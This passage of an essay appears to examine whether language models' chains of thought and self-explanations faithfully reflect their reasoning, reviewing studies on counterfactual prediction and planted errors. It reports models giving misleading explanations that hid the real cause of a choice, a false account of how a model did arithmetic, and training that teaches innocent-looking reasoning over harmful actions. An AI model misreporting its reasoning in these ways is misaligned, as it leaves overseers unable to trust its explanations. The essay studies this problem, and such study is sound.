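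Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out, and a chain that omits a hint may still describe steps that mattered. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

They are right that an omission isn't a false statement. A hint could lead a model to write a step that leads to the answer, and the chain would then be accurate but incomplete. But this omission is more serious than the one in "You missed payments". The applicant's missed payments were enough for a refusal whether or not the lender mentioned its other rule, whereas the model in a hint test would have answered differently without the hint. Anyone assessing whether the answer was justified needs to know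 that. Passing other tests also offers limited reassurance, since fidelity metrics often conflict.

The disagreement between the two papers is partly over the meaning of "faithfulness", which Barez and colleagues define to include completeness. Barez and colleagues also accept that a chain of thought can be informative without matching the internal computation step for step. A more useful question is when a model needs its written steps.

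Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by adding mistakes to chains of thought or paraphrasing them and checking whether the answers changed. Models relied heavily on the written steps for some tasks and mostly ignored them for others. Larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* later reported that reliance depends less on a model's size than on its training and how much computation the problem requires. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also plants errors in chains, similarly links the role of the written steps to the task's difficulty.

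This makes sense because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it may have to write down intermediate results in a long problem and use them later. It can probably apply two loan rules without writing anything down. If so, chains of thought are more dependable for long calculations, which a reader can often check directly, than for short judgments about people, where the chain of thought may be the reader's only evidence.

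### Predicting the model's other answers

Zerilli would accept an incomplete explanation that is brief and predicts what the system does. Several studies have applied a similar test, counterfactual simulatability, to language models. An observer sees a model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, the benefit of the explanation is

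$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 30%, because it would remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and the results were similar for chains of thought. This score is a better test than Zerilli's requirement that predictions be significantly better than chance, because an observer can often beat chance without an explanation, and the score counts only what the explanation adds.

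Mayne and colleagues also replaced some explanations with ones written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average benefit for the leading models in each family.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
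| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, though that model had no information about the first except its answer. Perhaps the models weigh evidence in similar ways, so an explanation by one may be largely true of another. But much of the benefit seems to come from stating a sensible reason for the answer, which a model can do without any insight into itself.

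Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The first explanation gave no sign that sex mattered. Explanations of these moral dilemmas had an average benefit of only 6%, against 43% for questions about diabetes. In the income questions, however, explanations were more often misleading when someone's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did, so the example isn't evidence that models generally hide prejudice.

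The predictors were language models, while Zerilli is concerned with what people can understand. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and models predicted a model's answers before and after reading its explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive but note that the study covered only one subject area.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real conversations for surprising responses and then edited the prompts to find the causes. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a line of computer code in 26 out of 30 attempts. The code named two values "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested the limits of a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. The researchers then tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity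 into words. Another language model, acting as an observer, predicted whether an edit would change such behavior no better with any of these tools than from the conversation alone.

The coding error suggests a limit to Mayne and colleagues' results, although the output of these tools is not a model's own explanation. A sensible explanation predicts a model's behavior well when the model behaves sensibly, as it often will with medical records. It is much less likely to predict a strange mistake, which is when someone would most want an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues improved models' predictions of their own behavior by training them on the results of such edits, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training the models to write better explanations had mixed results.

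### The assumption of good faith

Zerilli's argument also relies on good faith, because people's stated beliefs and goals predict their behavior only if those people are rational and truthful. In his 2022 paper, he did not consider this a problem for supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples such as the records of past offenders. He thought these systems were too simple to have deceptive motives, and saw no reason to expect their "reasons" to be less faithful than people's.

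That is reasonable for his parole network, which outputs only a risk score. A person has to explain the score, using LIME or another method. That person may have a motive to mislead, but the network can't produce a misleading explanation. A language model writes the explanation as well as the decision. Its developers usually train it partly on which replies people prefer, and people who can't see the computation may prefer a plausible explanation to a true one.

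Zerilli therefore can't extend his premise to language models, even if none of them has a deceptive motive. Claude gave a false account of how it added numbers, with no apparent reason to deceive. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that training can teach models to write innocent-looking reasoning while they do something harmful. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their encouraging results come from situations where models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

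Much of Zerilli's account still holds without the premise, because an observer who takes the intentional stance need not accept the beliefs and goals that a system states. The explanation "it wants to agree with the user" might predict some of the answers in Gema and colleagues' experiment better than the arguments the models wrote. Unlike a parole network's trivial goal, a language model's goal could be the most informative part of an explanation, and the model could omit it from its own account.

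A lender could therefore treat "She has missed three payments" as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the application with the payments corrected. It would have to repeat the test, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt for this reason. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even perfect explanations of one model, Qwen3-32B, could score no more than 78% on their measure because the model's answers were inconsistent. Such a model might refuse an applicant on one run and approve her on the next, and no reasons drawn from her file would explain the difference.
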